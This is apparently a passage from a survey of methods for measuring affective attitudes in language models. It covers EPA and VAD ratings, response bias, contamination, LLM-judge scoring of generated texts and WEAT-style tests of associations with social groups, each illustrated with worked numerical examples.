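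The mismatch between dimensions is more serious for anyone who wants a whole affective profile. A little algebra shows how it can coexist with strong correlations. Let $E$ and $P$ be people's evaluation and potency ratings, uncorrelated and each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the model's evaluation ratings equal people's, but its potency ratings are

$$P_{\text{model}}=0.8\,P+0.6\,E.$$

These potency ratings correlate with people's at 0.8. They also correlate with the model's evaluation ratings at 0.6, whereas people's potency and evaluation ratings are uncorrelated. So a questionnaire needs the same control for evaluation as a semantic axis does, even when the model's ratings on each dimension correlate well with human norms.

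### High correlations and an unfamiliar culture

*Cultura Ignota*, a conference abstract from August 2026, seems to contradict these correlations. It compares EPA ratings that ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini gave in 2026 with human ratings from North America, Asia, Africa and Europe, collected between 1980 and 2015. It concludes that the models' ratings are culturally distinct from those of every human culture in the comparison.

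Both findings can be true, because a correlation doesn't measure how far apart two sets of ratings are. Here are invented evaluation ratings for four concepts.

| Concept | Culture A | Culture B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| thief | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| boss | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| tourist | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| friend | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3 |

The two cultures' ratings correlate at 0.8 and differ by 0.5 points on average. The model's ratings correlate perfectly with culture A's and at 0.8 with culture B's, but they differ from A's by 1.0 point and from B's by 1.5 points. Judged by correlation, the model belongs to culture A, even though its ratings are further from both cultures' ratings than those are from each other.

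In this example, halving the model's ratings makes them identical to culture A's, so the "distinct culture" is only a tendency to use the ends of the scale. Combs and colleagues found this tendency, so a claim that a model's culture is alien needs to hold after the ratings are rescaled. It's unclear from the abstract whether this one does. The difference could also reflect change over time, because the most recent human ratings are about a decade older than the models' answers.

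Two cultures could still differ in a real way when their ratings correlate highly. Heise traces misunderstandings between the cultures in Osgood's atlas to small variations in feeling or to the few subjects on which they differ sharply. A correlation across thousands of words mostly reflects agreement on comparisons such as a thief being worse than a friend. It is barely affected by disagreement over whether a boss is better than a tourist, which is the only difference between the two cultures in the table.

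### Separating response bias from idiosyncrasy

A model may rate a group highly because it rates everything highly. Kriegmair and Wulff set out to separate such general habits from judgements about particular words. They collected 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words from ten models with public weights and split each rating into five parts:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\epsilon_{ijk}$$

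The first term, $\mu$, is the overall average rating. The term $\tau_i$ is how far word $i$'s average rating across models is above or below $\mu$, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s tendency to rate all words high or low, and $\iota_{ij}$ is the deviation specific to model $j$'s rating of word $i$. The last term, $\epsilon_{ijk}$, is noise between repetitions.

Suppose one model rates *nurse* 6 and *lawyer* 4 for goodness, and another rates them 8 and 4. The overall average is 5.5. On average, *nurse* scores 1.5 above this and *lawyer* 1.5 below, and the second model rates concepts half a point higher than the overall average. Its expected rating for *nurse* is therefore 5.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7.5. It actually gives 8, half a point more than expected, and it rates *lawyer* half a point lower than expected. Only these half-point differences show how the second model differs in its view of nurses and lawyers.

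On average across the 14 kinds of rating, consensus between the models accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Idiosyncrasy accounted for 4.8% of the variance in ratings of valence, but 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. It was not random, since a model's idiosyncrasies on 13 kinds of rating explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance in its idiosyncrasies on the remaining kind as other models' idiosyncrasies did.

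The models' evaluation ratings mostly agree across the vocabulary. They could still differ considerably for a few social groups, since those differences would hardly show among 100,000 words.

The method probably counts some response bias as idiosyncrasy. The term $\beta_j$ captures a model's tendency to shift every rating up or down, but not a tendency to stretch them. The model in the table of cultures has the same average as culture A, so the formula would assign the whole difference between them to $\iota_{ij}$. Standardising each model's ratings first, so that all have the same average and spread, would remove this stretching. The high figure for arousal may also come partly from the prompt's unusual scale, which ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. Any model that sometimes reversed the scale would have produced large, irregular deviations.

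### Severity and option order

Some habits of scale use are common to many models. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed nine models on a scale that its researchers had calibrated with human judgements of hate speech. They used Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, in which the odds of choosing answer $k$ over the answer just below it depend on the comment, the question and the rater:

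$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how hateful a comment must be to get a high answer on that question, $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$, and $\alpha$ is the rater's severity. Lowering severity by one unit multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful answer by about 2.7. All nine models had lower severity than the median human, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. A researcher who compared raw scores could mistake this difference between raters for a difference between comments. Comparing comments rated by the same model avoids the problem, as long as the model's severity is the same for all of them.

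Models may also be biased towards high numbers or a particular position in the list of options. Kriegmair and Wulff cite earlier research in which models' personality scores shifted with the order of the options. Asking twice, with the scale reversed the second time, can cancel a simple bias. Suppose a model would rate a concept $r$ on a scale from 1 to 9, but it adds $b$ to every answer. It answers $r+b$ on the normal scale and $(10-r)+b$ on the reversed one. Converting the second answer back to the normal scale gives $r-b$, and the average of the two is $r$.

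This precaution made little difference for GPT-4o. When Martínez and colleagues reversed the valence scale, the correlation with human ratings fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, and averaging the ratings from both directions didn't improve it. But they were ranking thousands of words with very different valences. An effect of scale direction too small to disturb such a ranking could still change which of two groups with nearly equal ratings scores higher.

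### Norms in the training data

The human ratings in these comparisons were online before the models were trained, so the models may partly be reproducing them. Martínez and colleagues tested this with 96 expressions that had no published valence ratings and another 96 that had no published arousal ratings. They drew each set at random from bands covering GPT-4o's whole range of ratings and paid people to rate the expressions. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the new human ratings at 0.95 for valence and 0.92 for arousal. Sampling evenly across the range produces higher correlations than simple random sampling would, and many of the expressions contain words that appear in the older lists. Even so, memorised lists can't account for most of GPT-4o's success, because the combinations of words it rated were not in them.

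Contamination is a larger problem with personality and values questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2026) examined 21 models and four questionnaires, and found strong contamination for two popular ones, the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Models had memorised items and could also adjust their answers to reach a target score. Answers on a semantic differential are even easier to adjust, because it is obvious which end of a good–bad scale is more flattering.

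New targets, such as a recently founded company or a new AI system, may have no published ratings for a model to memorise, but that also leaves none to check the model against. Conde and colleagues' guide advises collecting fresh human ratings for a sample of the targets, which would address both memorisation and the lack of ratings for comparison.

### Reluctance to judge

Training models to be even-handed about social groups can affect questionnaire results in ways that norms for ordinary words don't reveal. One sign is missing answers. Ogg and colleagues dropped any item that triggered a model's content filter. Conde and colleagues report that models sometimes skipped a taboo word and went on to the next, which in an automated study can attach every later rating to the wrong word. When a model refused, Kriegmair and Wulff asked again with a prompt that stressed the scientific purpose or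 assigned a role. This kept missing answers below 3% for each kind of rating, but models then rated the most sensitive words under a different prompt from the rest.

The name a researcher chooses for a group can also affect its rating. Martínez and colleagues found seven rare expressions containing outdated slurs, such as *hare lip*, among those that GPT-4o rated as extremely negative but not arousing. The negative ratings probably reflect how offensive the label is, not how bad the thing is. Using several names for each group would help distinguish the two.

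A model may also answer every question about a group with the midpoint. Expected ratings can still differ between groups that get the same answer. Suppose a model answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 for two groups, with a probability of 0.90 each time. For the first group, it gives 5 a probability of 0.08 and 3 a probability of 0.02, and for the second group these two probabilities are swapped. The expected ratings are then 4.06 and 3.94. A gap this small could easily come from the wording or the order of the options, so it is meaningful only if it persists across many versions of the prompt.

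Even if the gap disappears, the model's associations with the two groups may differ. Comparing the model with its version from before assistant training can show whether the training changed the answers, but not whether it changed the associations behind them. Researchers have therefore also prompted models for word associations and scored the affect in their free text, without asking for a judgement outright.

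## Scoring the affect in what models write

To score free text, researchers ask a model to write about a named target and then pass the text to a second model, the judge. The judge rates how positive, intense and powerful the text makes the target seem, and these ratings are the valence, arousal and dominance scores. People rate a sample of the same texts to check the judge.

*VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 2,613 targets from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. The targets include politicians, countries, religions, social groups and historical events, and 60% are flagged as politically, socially or historically sensitive. Six models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, each wrote a short evaluation of every target, for a total of 15,678 texts. A Qwen model judged the texts from five of the models, and a Gemma model judged those from the sixth because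 it was also a Qwen model. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

### The target and the whole text

A text's tone can differ from its attitude toward the people it describes. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "regard" for the attitude toward a particular group. In the paper's examples, where XYZ stands for the group, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has a negative tone but shows positive regard for XYZ, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has a positive tone but shows negative regard. In about 300 sentences written by models, people's ratings of tone and regard correlated at 0.95 when the sentence was about someone's reputation, but only at 0.70 when it was about their job. Sentences about jobs tend to use neutral words, even for jobs that people look down on.

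Word lists cannot make this distinction. Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, scored texts about social groups by combining the valence, arousal or dominance scores $w_i$ of their words, rescaled so that 0 is neutral:

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\,w_i^2}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The formula gives more weight to emotional words. For three words with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.1, it gives 0.64, whereas the plain average is 0.27. *Died* and *alone* still lower a text's score, whoever the text is about. In *VIBE*, average valence scores from Mohammad's lexicon correlated with the Qwen judge's scores at about 0.60, whereas two judge models' scores correlated at 0.95.

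To compare scores for the target with scores for the whole text, Chetvergov and colleagues had the judge rescore 15,626 of the texts as a whole, using a prompt that left out the target. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.095 for valence, 0.091 for arousal and 0.170 for dominance. Some of the largest differences were for targets like racism and anti-Chinese sentiment, probably because a text can condemn racism in a confident, constructive tone.

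When GPT-4o-mini scored the same targets in the same texts, its scores differed from Qwen's by an average of 0.047 for valence, 0.101 for arousal and 0.159 for dominance. Changing the question put to the judge therefore changed valence scores about twice as much as changing the judge did. For arousal and dominance, the two changes had about the same effect.

Telling the judge who the target is also has a drawback, because the judge may rely on prior knowledge and give a powerful regime a high dominance score whatever the text contains. For this reason, Sheng and colleagues and Dhamala and colleagues replaced names with placeholders before scoring. Labels can sway people too. In an experiment in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), human coders were more likely to rate political statements positively if the statements carried the name of Austria's Green Party, and negatively if they carried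 the name of the far-right Freedom Party. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' agreement with a statement depends on the supposed author's nationality. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) instructs the judge to score the portrayal in the text and not its own beliefs. A stronger safeguard would be to score each text again with the name hidden and check whether the result changes.

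### What favourability misses

Many studies record only how favourable a text is. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer of the description probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". *VIBE* classes this as scoring the whole response, but the question was about the named person.

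Chetvergov and colleagues added favourability scores to their own data and found that these correlated with valence at 0.95 for the short evaluations and 0.87 for neutral descriptions of the same targets. In a replication with 129,181 descriptions of political figures, the correlation was 0.76. Arousal and dominance varied considerably among texts with similar favourability (an average standard deviation of 0.18), so favourability predicted them poorly. The table shows some targets from the neutral descriptions, with scores averaged over the six models.

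| Target | Favourability | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Roosevelt | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Joe Biden | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Dutch East India Company | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Khmer Rouge | not published | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Rohingya | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The Khmer Rouge, who killed well over a million people in Cambodia in the 1970s, and the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, have the same valence but opposite dominance.

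The scores for the Rohingya also reveal a problem with the valence measure. Favourability and target-directed valence should both reflect how positively a text portrays the target, but favourability is 0.93 and valence is zero. This is probably because the texts sympathise with the Rohingya while describing their persecution, which lowers the judge's valence score. This is the same confusion as with the kind man who died alone, and asking about the target was supposed to prevent it.

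Unless the unpublished favourability score for the Khmer Rouge is close to the Rohingya's 0.93, favourability distinguishes the two groups and valence does not. A researcher studying attitudes toward groups would then do better here with favourability and dominance than with valence and dominance. *VIBE* concludes instead that favourability hides a negative portrayal and cannot distinguish the two groups.

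A low valence score may also reflect the facts, since an accurate encyclopedia article about the Khmer Rouge would score low too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) corrects for this by taking the model's score for negative regard and subtracting the score of a Wikipedia text. Chetvergov and colleagues have no such baseline, so their scores are more useful for comparing models on the same target than for comparing targets.

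### Hidden affect and the second judge

In 3,185 of the short evaluations, valence was between 0.45 and 0.55. The primary judges gave 41% of these near-neutral texts an arousal of at least 0.70, or a dominance of at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. Chetvergov and colleagues call this hidden affect, because a positive–negative score would not show it. One text about the Mongol invasions, for instance, scored 0.5 for both favourability and valence but 0.8 for arousal and 1.0 for dominance.

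This finding almost disappears when a second judge has to agree. The check used a slightly different set of 2,904 texts, chosen because their favourability was near neutral. The primary judge found hidden affect in 42.4% of them, but both judges found it in only 19 (0.7%). The second judge confirmed 5.0% of the primary judge's findings on arousal and 1.1% of those on dominance.

On these texts, the two judges' dominance scores correlated at only 0.09, compared with 0.57 across the whole dataset. The second judge's scores barely varied (a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.21 for the first), so they rarely reached either threshold. Chetvergov and colleagues think the judges use different criteria for dominance when a text is neither positive nor negative. The second judge may be missing real differences, or the first judge's scores may reflect prior associations with the target as well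 as the text. Only human ratings of power for these texts could settle this. Until someone collects them, the 41% may reflect how one judge scores as much as what the models wrote.

Even where the first judge is right, a text can be high in dominance without involving any emotion, since a dispassionate account of a president still describes a powerful person. The judge found hidden affect in 77% of near-neutral texts about politicians but only 15% of those about abstract phenomena.

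High arousal in near-neutral texts would be more surprising. For *DimStance*, Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people rate valence and arousal toward 11,746 targets in human-written texts in five languages. Arousal tended to be lowest near neutral valence and to rise toward both extremes.

### Arousal and generic answers

Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *REGARD*, compared 19 models on 500 targets from 12 post-Soviet countries. They asked each model in Russian for its opinion of each target, in four or five sentences with a clear stance and no numerical ratings. They used Qwen and GPT-4o-mini to judge every text.

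The models differed more in arousal than in valence. Average arousal ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, and average valence from 0.61 to 0.76. For example, YandexGPT called the 1988 earthquake in Spitak, Armenia, one of the most destructive events in the country's history and stressed the importance of earthquake safety, while Gemma wrote of a colossal catastrophe and a wound that had never healed. Both texts scored low on valence (0.20 for YandexGPT and 0.05 for Gemma), but their arousal scores differed more (0.60 and 0.95).

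Models that gave more generic answers scored lower on arousal, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 19 models. The judge marked 55% of answers as generic for YandexGPT, which had the lowest arousal, and about 1% for GLM-4.7, which had the highest. The share of generic answers was almost unrelated to valence (0.17), so a model can avoid taking a stance without sounding less positive. Part of the −0.81 correlation comes from the scoring method, because the same judge rated both genericness and arousal, and a noncommittal text is likely to seem both generic and calm.

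Still, generic answers explain only part of the difference. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by their average scores and their rates of generic answers. Average arousal was 0.36 in the most evasive group and 0.53 in the most expressive. When they left out the generic answers, the gap was still 0.14.

The models did not group by country. YandexGPT was in the evasive group, while GigaChat, also Russian, was in the expressive one, and Qwen models were in all three. Chetvergov and colleagues suggest that a model's group depends on how its developers train it to handle requests for opinions, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

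### Agreement on each axis

The main finding about these 19 models concerns arousal, the axis on which the two judges agree least. The table gives correlations, except in the last row, which gives Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Study | Comparison | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VIBE* | Two judge models | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
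| *VIBE* | Judge and the average of four people | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| *VIBE* | Pairs of people | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| *REGARD* | Two judge models | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| *REGARD* | Average of both judges and of three people | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| *REGARD* | Among people (alpha) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In *VIBE*, the judge agreed with people better than people agreed with one another, but only because the researchers compared it with an average of four people, which is more reliable than one person's rating. If individuals correlate at $r$, the averages of two groups of $n$ people should correlate at

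$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For four people, this gives 0.94 for valence, 0.80 for arousal and 0.90 for dominance. The judge's 0.94, 0.77 and 0.86 are therefore about what a second group of four people would achieve.

The check has two other weaknesses. First, a Qwen model wrote the texts that people rated and a Qwen model also judged them, a combination that the rest of the study avoided. Second, people didn't rate dominance directly. They chose emotions that the text expressed toward the target, and the researchers converted these labels into scores. Choosing *fear* for the Khmer Rouge would probably have lowered the regime's dominance score, which would then mix the rater's sense of control with the target's power.

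*REGARD* has the better test, because 15 people rated 300 texts on sliders for all three axes. They agreed with one another much less, especially on dominance. With alpha in place of $r$, the formula predicts that ratings from a second group of three people would correlate with the first group's at 0.77 for valence, 0.54 for arousal and 0.44 for dominance. The judges did slightly better on every axis, so much of the uncertainty about arousal and dominance comes from the human ratings.

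Other judge models also match human ratings more closely on valence than on arousal and dominance. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models rate 2,000 English sentences for their effect on a reader. Correlations with human ratings were 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal and dominance. The researchers suggest that valence is easier because explicit words like *love* and *sad* express it, while arousal and dominance depend more on context.

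Averaging over many texts cancels some of the errors. The two judges' arousal scores for single texts correlated at only 0.46, but the judges ranked the 19 models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) likewise found that judges agreed with people much better on models' averages than on single texts. So the ranking of models by arousal is more trustworthy than the arousal score of any one text.

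But averaging does not remove errors that all the judges share. For a text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, the judges' average valence was 0.90, but people gave it 0.43. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute this to diplomatic wording in which people sensed ambivalence. If judges regularly score politeness as approval, a model that writes politely will appear positive toward every group. Training the judge on human ratings may help. The best fine-tuned model Becker and colleagues tested had an average error of 1.32 on their nine-point scales, compared with 1.58 for the best model they only prompted.

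### How the prompt changes the portrayal

Chetvergov and colleagues also varied the prompt in five ways and measured how far the average profiles moved. Changing the situation, for example from hostile to breaking news, moved them by 0.34 on average. Changing the type of task moved them by 0.15, and the depth of role-play by 0.09. Changing the topic of the surrounding dialogue and changing the language of the instructions each moved them by about 0.03. In an extreme case, Gemma's portrayal of the racing driver Ayrton Senna scored 0 for both valence and dominance in a hostile situation and 1 for both in a breaking-news situation.

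The kind of prompt change explained 14.1% of the variation in how far individual scores moved, and the choice of model explained 1.0%. Roughly 81% remained unexplained. Models can still portray the same target differently, because these percentages only describe how much scores move when the prompt changes. When asked for a neutral description of the Uyghurs, Gemma wrote a text with a valence of 0.00 and GigaChat wrote one with a valence of 0.70. As with the Rohingya, that gap may reflect how much each model wrote about persecution.

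Even the wording of a prompt can change the affect measured. In *REGARD*, the difference in arousal between the evasive and expressive groups shrank when the prompt changed from "What do you think about" the target to "Tell me about" the target. It shrank further with "Describe your attitude toward" the target, even though that prompt, like the original, asks for an opinion. OpenAI found that framing also matters in tests of political bias. Its models stayed nearly objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

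A text score measures how one judge rates a model's portrayal of a target in response to one prompt. Like a reading from activations, it is evidence of an attitude only if it persists when the framing changes. For text scores, a second judge should also give a similar score.

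## Attitudes toward social groups

Much of the research on models' attitudes toward social groups descends from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. The test measures people's associations by differences in how quickly they sort words.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), replaced reaction times with cosines between word vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as names typical of two groups, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word $w$ gets a score,

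$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf w,\mathbf a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf w,\mathbf b),$$

and the effect size compares the two groups' average scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

If every vector has length 1, the cosines are dot products and the score becomes

$$s(w)=\mathbf w\cdot\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\mathbf a-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\mathbf b\Big).$$

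The part in brackets is an evaluation axis, because it points from the unpleasant words to the pleasant ones. It differs from an axis built from pairs of opposites only in that it averages the words at each end before subtracting, so the words don't need to form pairs. The axis's length cancels out of the effect size. With pleasant and unpleasant words, WEAT therefore compares two groups' average evaluation scores.

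Suppose two names from one group score 0.3 and 0.1, and two from another score −0.1 and −0.3. The averages differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.22, so $d$ is 1.79. It would still be 1.79 if every score were ten times smaller, or 0.5 higher, which would put both groups on the pleasant side. The effect size measures how cleanly the names separate, but not how far apart the groups are or whether the embedding associates either with anything unpleasant. It also can't exceed 2, because a wider gap between the groups increases the standard deviation too.

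Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The table compares their main results with those of the human studies they were replicating. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large.

| Target words | Attribute words | People (IAT) | GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
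| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

GloVe reproduced every stereotype they tested. But they warn against comparing the numbers in the two columns, because the human tests sample people and WEAT samples words. So GloVe's 1.81 for careers and families doesn't mean that its stereotype is stronger than people's.

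The result for African American names is still large. An effect size of 1.41 means that the two groups' average scores are about two within-group standard deviations apart. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American name would score higher than a randomly chosen African American name about 92% of the time.

WEAT has no neutral point. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) reports that many studies also use short word lists and no control words, such as neutral descriptions of people. Without controls, a researcher can't tell whether an embedding places one group near unpleasant words or the other group unusually near pleasant ones.

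Some associations are also accurate. Caliskan and colleagues used a related test on 50 occupations and found that the strength of each occupation's association with women in GloVe's vectors correlated at 0.90 with the share of its workers in the United States who were women in 2015.

Only the first four rows of the table concern evaluation. The gender tests use other axes, and the sexes may hardly differ on evaluation. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) again found European American names more pleasant than African American ones, but found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names. If so, any difference in affect between the sexes would have to lie on the other two dimensions.

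### What potency and activity add

Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, measured all three dimensions, which they called sentiment (evaluation), power (potency) and agency (activity), in descriptions of people. They trained a regression to predict a word's three scores in Mohammad's lexicon from its vectors in BERT or ELMo, a similar early model. They then applied the regression to each mention of a person. On held-out words, the ELMo version's predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for sentiment, 0.78 for power and 0.76 for agency.

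In a plot summary of the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the Joker had the lowest sentiment score but the highest agency score and a high power score. Sentiment alone would have shown only that he is the villain. Rachel Dawes, the main love interest, had a low power score, as did the love interest in an Indiana Jones film.

News coverage of real women gave less clear results. Field and Tsvetkov scored *Forbes* magazine's 20 most powerful people of 2016. The three women, Angela Merkel, Theresa May and Janet Yellen, had lower power scores than men of similar rank. Field and Tsvetkov conclude that the press describes these women as less powerful than they are. But the researchers represented each full name by the vector for its first word, so Merkel's score came from *Angela*. They acknowledge that other people with the same first names may have influenced the result.

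Among top tennis players, women averaged 0.58 for sentiment and men 0.54, while for power women averaged 0.52 and men 0.57. The power scores took into account how often the press mentioned each player, and the gap in power disappeared without that component, so it reflected a difference in press attention rather than in potency.

Many low-agency words in the lexicon are objects, such as *table*, and many high-agency words are people, such as *dictator*. The regression for agency may therefore have partly learned to distinguish people from objects, which would not help it compare two groups of people.

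Field and Tsvetkov tested their power scores on articles about sexual misconduct allegations against the comedian Aziz Ansari, comparing the scores with readers' judgments of who seemed more powerful. Their methods agreed with readers on 42 to 49% of 383 pairs, slightly worse than guessing. When they hid the names from BERT and used an axis instead of the regression, accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. A verb-based method from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) reached 71% on a subset of 49 pairs.

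Field and Tsvetkov think the models had learned from their training text that certain people are powerful, and that this overrode how those people were described in the articles. This is an error for someone studying the articles, but it is the attitude that someone studying the model is looking for, because it is tied to the name regardless of the surrounding text. Scoring the same sentences with the name visible and then hidden would measure it directly.

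### Stereotype profiles in contextual vectors

Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, looked for dimensions of warmth and competence in twelve models, from BERT to Llama 3. They built a warmth axis by averaging the vectors of words like *friendliness* and *benevolent* in example sentences and subtracting the average for words like *unfriendly* and *evil*. They built a competence axis the same way.

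Because the two axes can overlap, the researchers in effect found the amounts of warmth and competence that together come closest to a name's vector, rather than projecting the name onto each axis separately. Suppose the warmth axis is (1, 0) and the competence axis is (0.6, 0.8). A name at (1, 0) has a projection of 0.6 on the competence axis, but one unit of warmth and no competence reproduces it exactly, so its scores are 1 for warmth and 0 for competence.

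They then scored 100 common female names and 100 common male names in neutral sentences such as "This is Mary". Female names scored significantly higher on warmth in all twelve models, and male names scored significantly higher on competence in ten. The competence difference was not significant in OLMo, and female names scored higher in GPT-Neo. The GPT-Neo result is weak evidence either way, because the model's raw competence scores were on the correct side of zero for only 33% of test words.

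The study includes two Llama models before and after assistant training, and the pattern for names is present in all four, so the training did not remove the association from the models' activations. The differences were less consistent for a set of nine words for each gender, such as *aunt* and *uncle*. Only the four Llama models had a significant difference, and only in warmth.

These results fit with the lack of a clear sentiment gap. In the ratings that Kervyn and colleagues collected, evaluation rose with both warmth and competence, while potency rose with competence but tended to fall with warmth. If female names are warmer and male names more competent, the two differences partly cancel in evaluation but add up in potency, so a study that measured only evaluation could find almost no difference between them.

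### How context and tokenisation change valence

Scores from contextual vectors depend on choices that don't arise with GloVe. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) examined these choices in the 12-layer version of GPT-2. They scored single words for valence with a version of WEAT and correlated the scores with human ratings.

To test the effect of context, they put each word in a neutral sentence ("This is" followed by the word), in a random Reddit comment, and in sentences that matched or contradicted its valence. A contradictory sentence might describe an awful thing as very pleasant to think about. In layer 8, the correlations for the neutral, random and contradictory sentences were within 0.01 of one another. In layer 11, the correlation stayed at 0.76 for neutral sentences but fell to 0.55 for contradictory ones. Scores from the middle of this model therefore mainly reflect the word,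 while scores from near the end also reflect what the sentence says about it.

Tokenisation had an even larger effect. The correlation was already 0.70 in the embedding matrix for single-token words, but peaked at only 0.46, in layer 8, for words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. This matters for comparisons of names, because models tend to split rare names. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names that were too rare in GloVe's training text. If a model splits one group's names more often than another's, the first group's scores will be less accurate, and the comparison may partly measure how common the names are.

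The last layer can also hide associations. A few very large components dominate its vectors, so almost any two words have a cosine above 0.99. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed these components, the correlation between valence scores computed from the vectors and human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.76, and eight of ten WEAT tests gave more stereotypical results. A low bias score from a model's last layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the association, unless the researcher has shown that the same vectors reproduce human valence ratings for ordinary words.

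### Comparing people's associations with models'

WEAT and the IAT give numbers in different units. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, avoided this problem by comparing people and models on the same task. They used existing data in which people, Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku had responded to each of about 12,000 cues with three associated words, with 100 repetitions per cue. They then built one network for people and one for each model, linking cues to responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses.

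To score a group, the researchers gave its name some "activation" and let it spread to linked words. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. If *buddhist* starts with 100 units and has links of strength 30 to *monk* and 20 to *temple*, it keeps 50 units and passes 30 to *monk* and 20 to *temple*. After many steps, the researchers tested whether the words with the most activation tended to be words that people rate as pleasant. The table compares the results with those from word embeddings.

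| Comparison | Word embeddings | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | European American names more pleasant than African American ones | *european* highest, *african* lowest | *african* still low, but *european* not highest |
| Gender stereotypes | Strong | Strongest of the four networks | Present in all three, weakest in Mistral |
| Religion | Not among the WEAT results | *christian* above *muslim* | *muslim* above *christian* in Mistral and Llama 3 |
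| Sexual orientation | Not among the WEAT results | Almost no differences | Differences in all three |

The negative associations of *african* persist in all three models, but they need not be hostile. If the models associate *african* with words like *slavery* or *famine*, its score will fall because of what people have suffered, as happened with the valence scores for the Rohingya. This explanation is less plausible for the names in WEAT, since a first name has no direct link to such events.

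Gender stereotypes are weaker in the models than in people. Still, pairs such as *feminine* and *compassionate*, or *masculine* and *forceful*, had stronger connections than the opposite pairings in every network, although Haiku linked *courageous* more with *female* than with *male*.

On religion, the order reverses in two models, and on sexual orientation the models show differences between groups that are barely present in people. Llama 3's associations were more positive for *gay* and *lesbian* and more negative for *bisexual*. Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias during training. This is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions from before that training. Another possible explanation for the religion results is that the models reflect other populations' views of Islam, since the human data come mostly from native English speakers.

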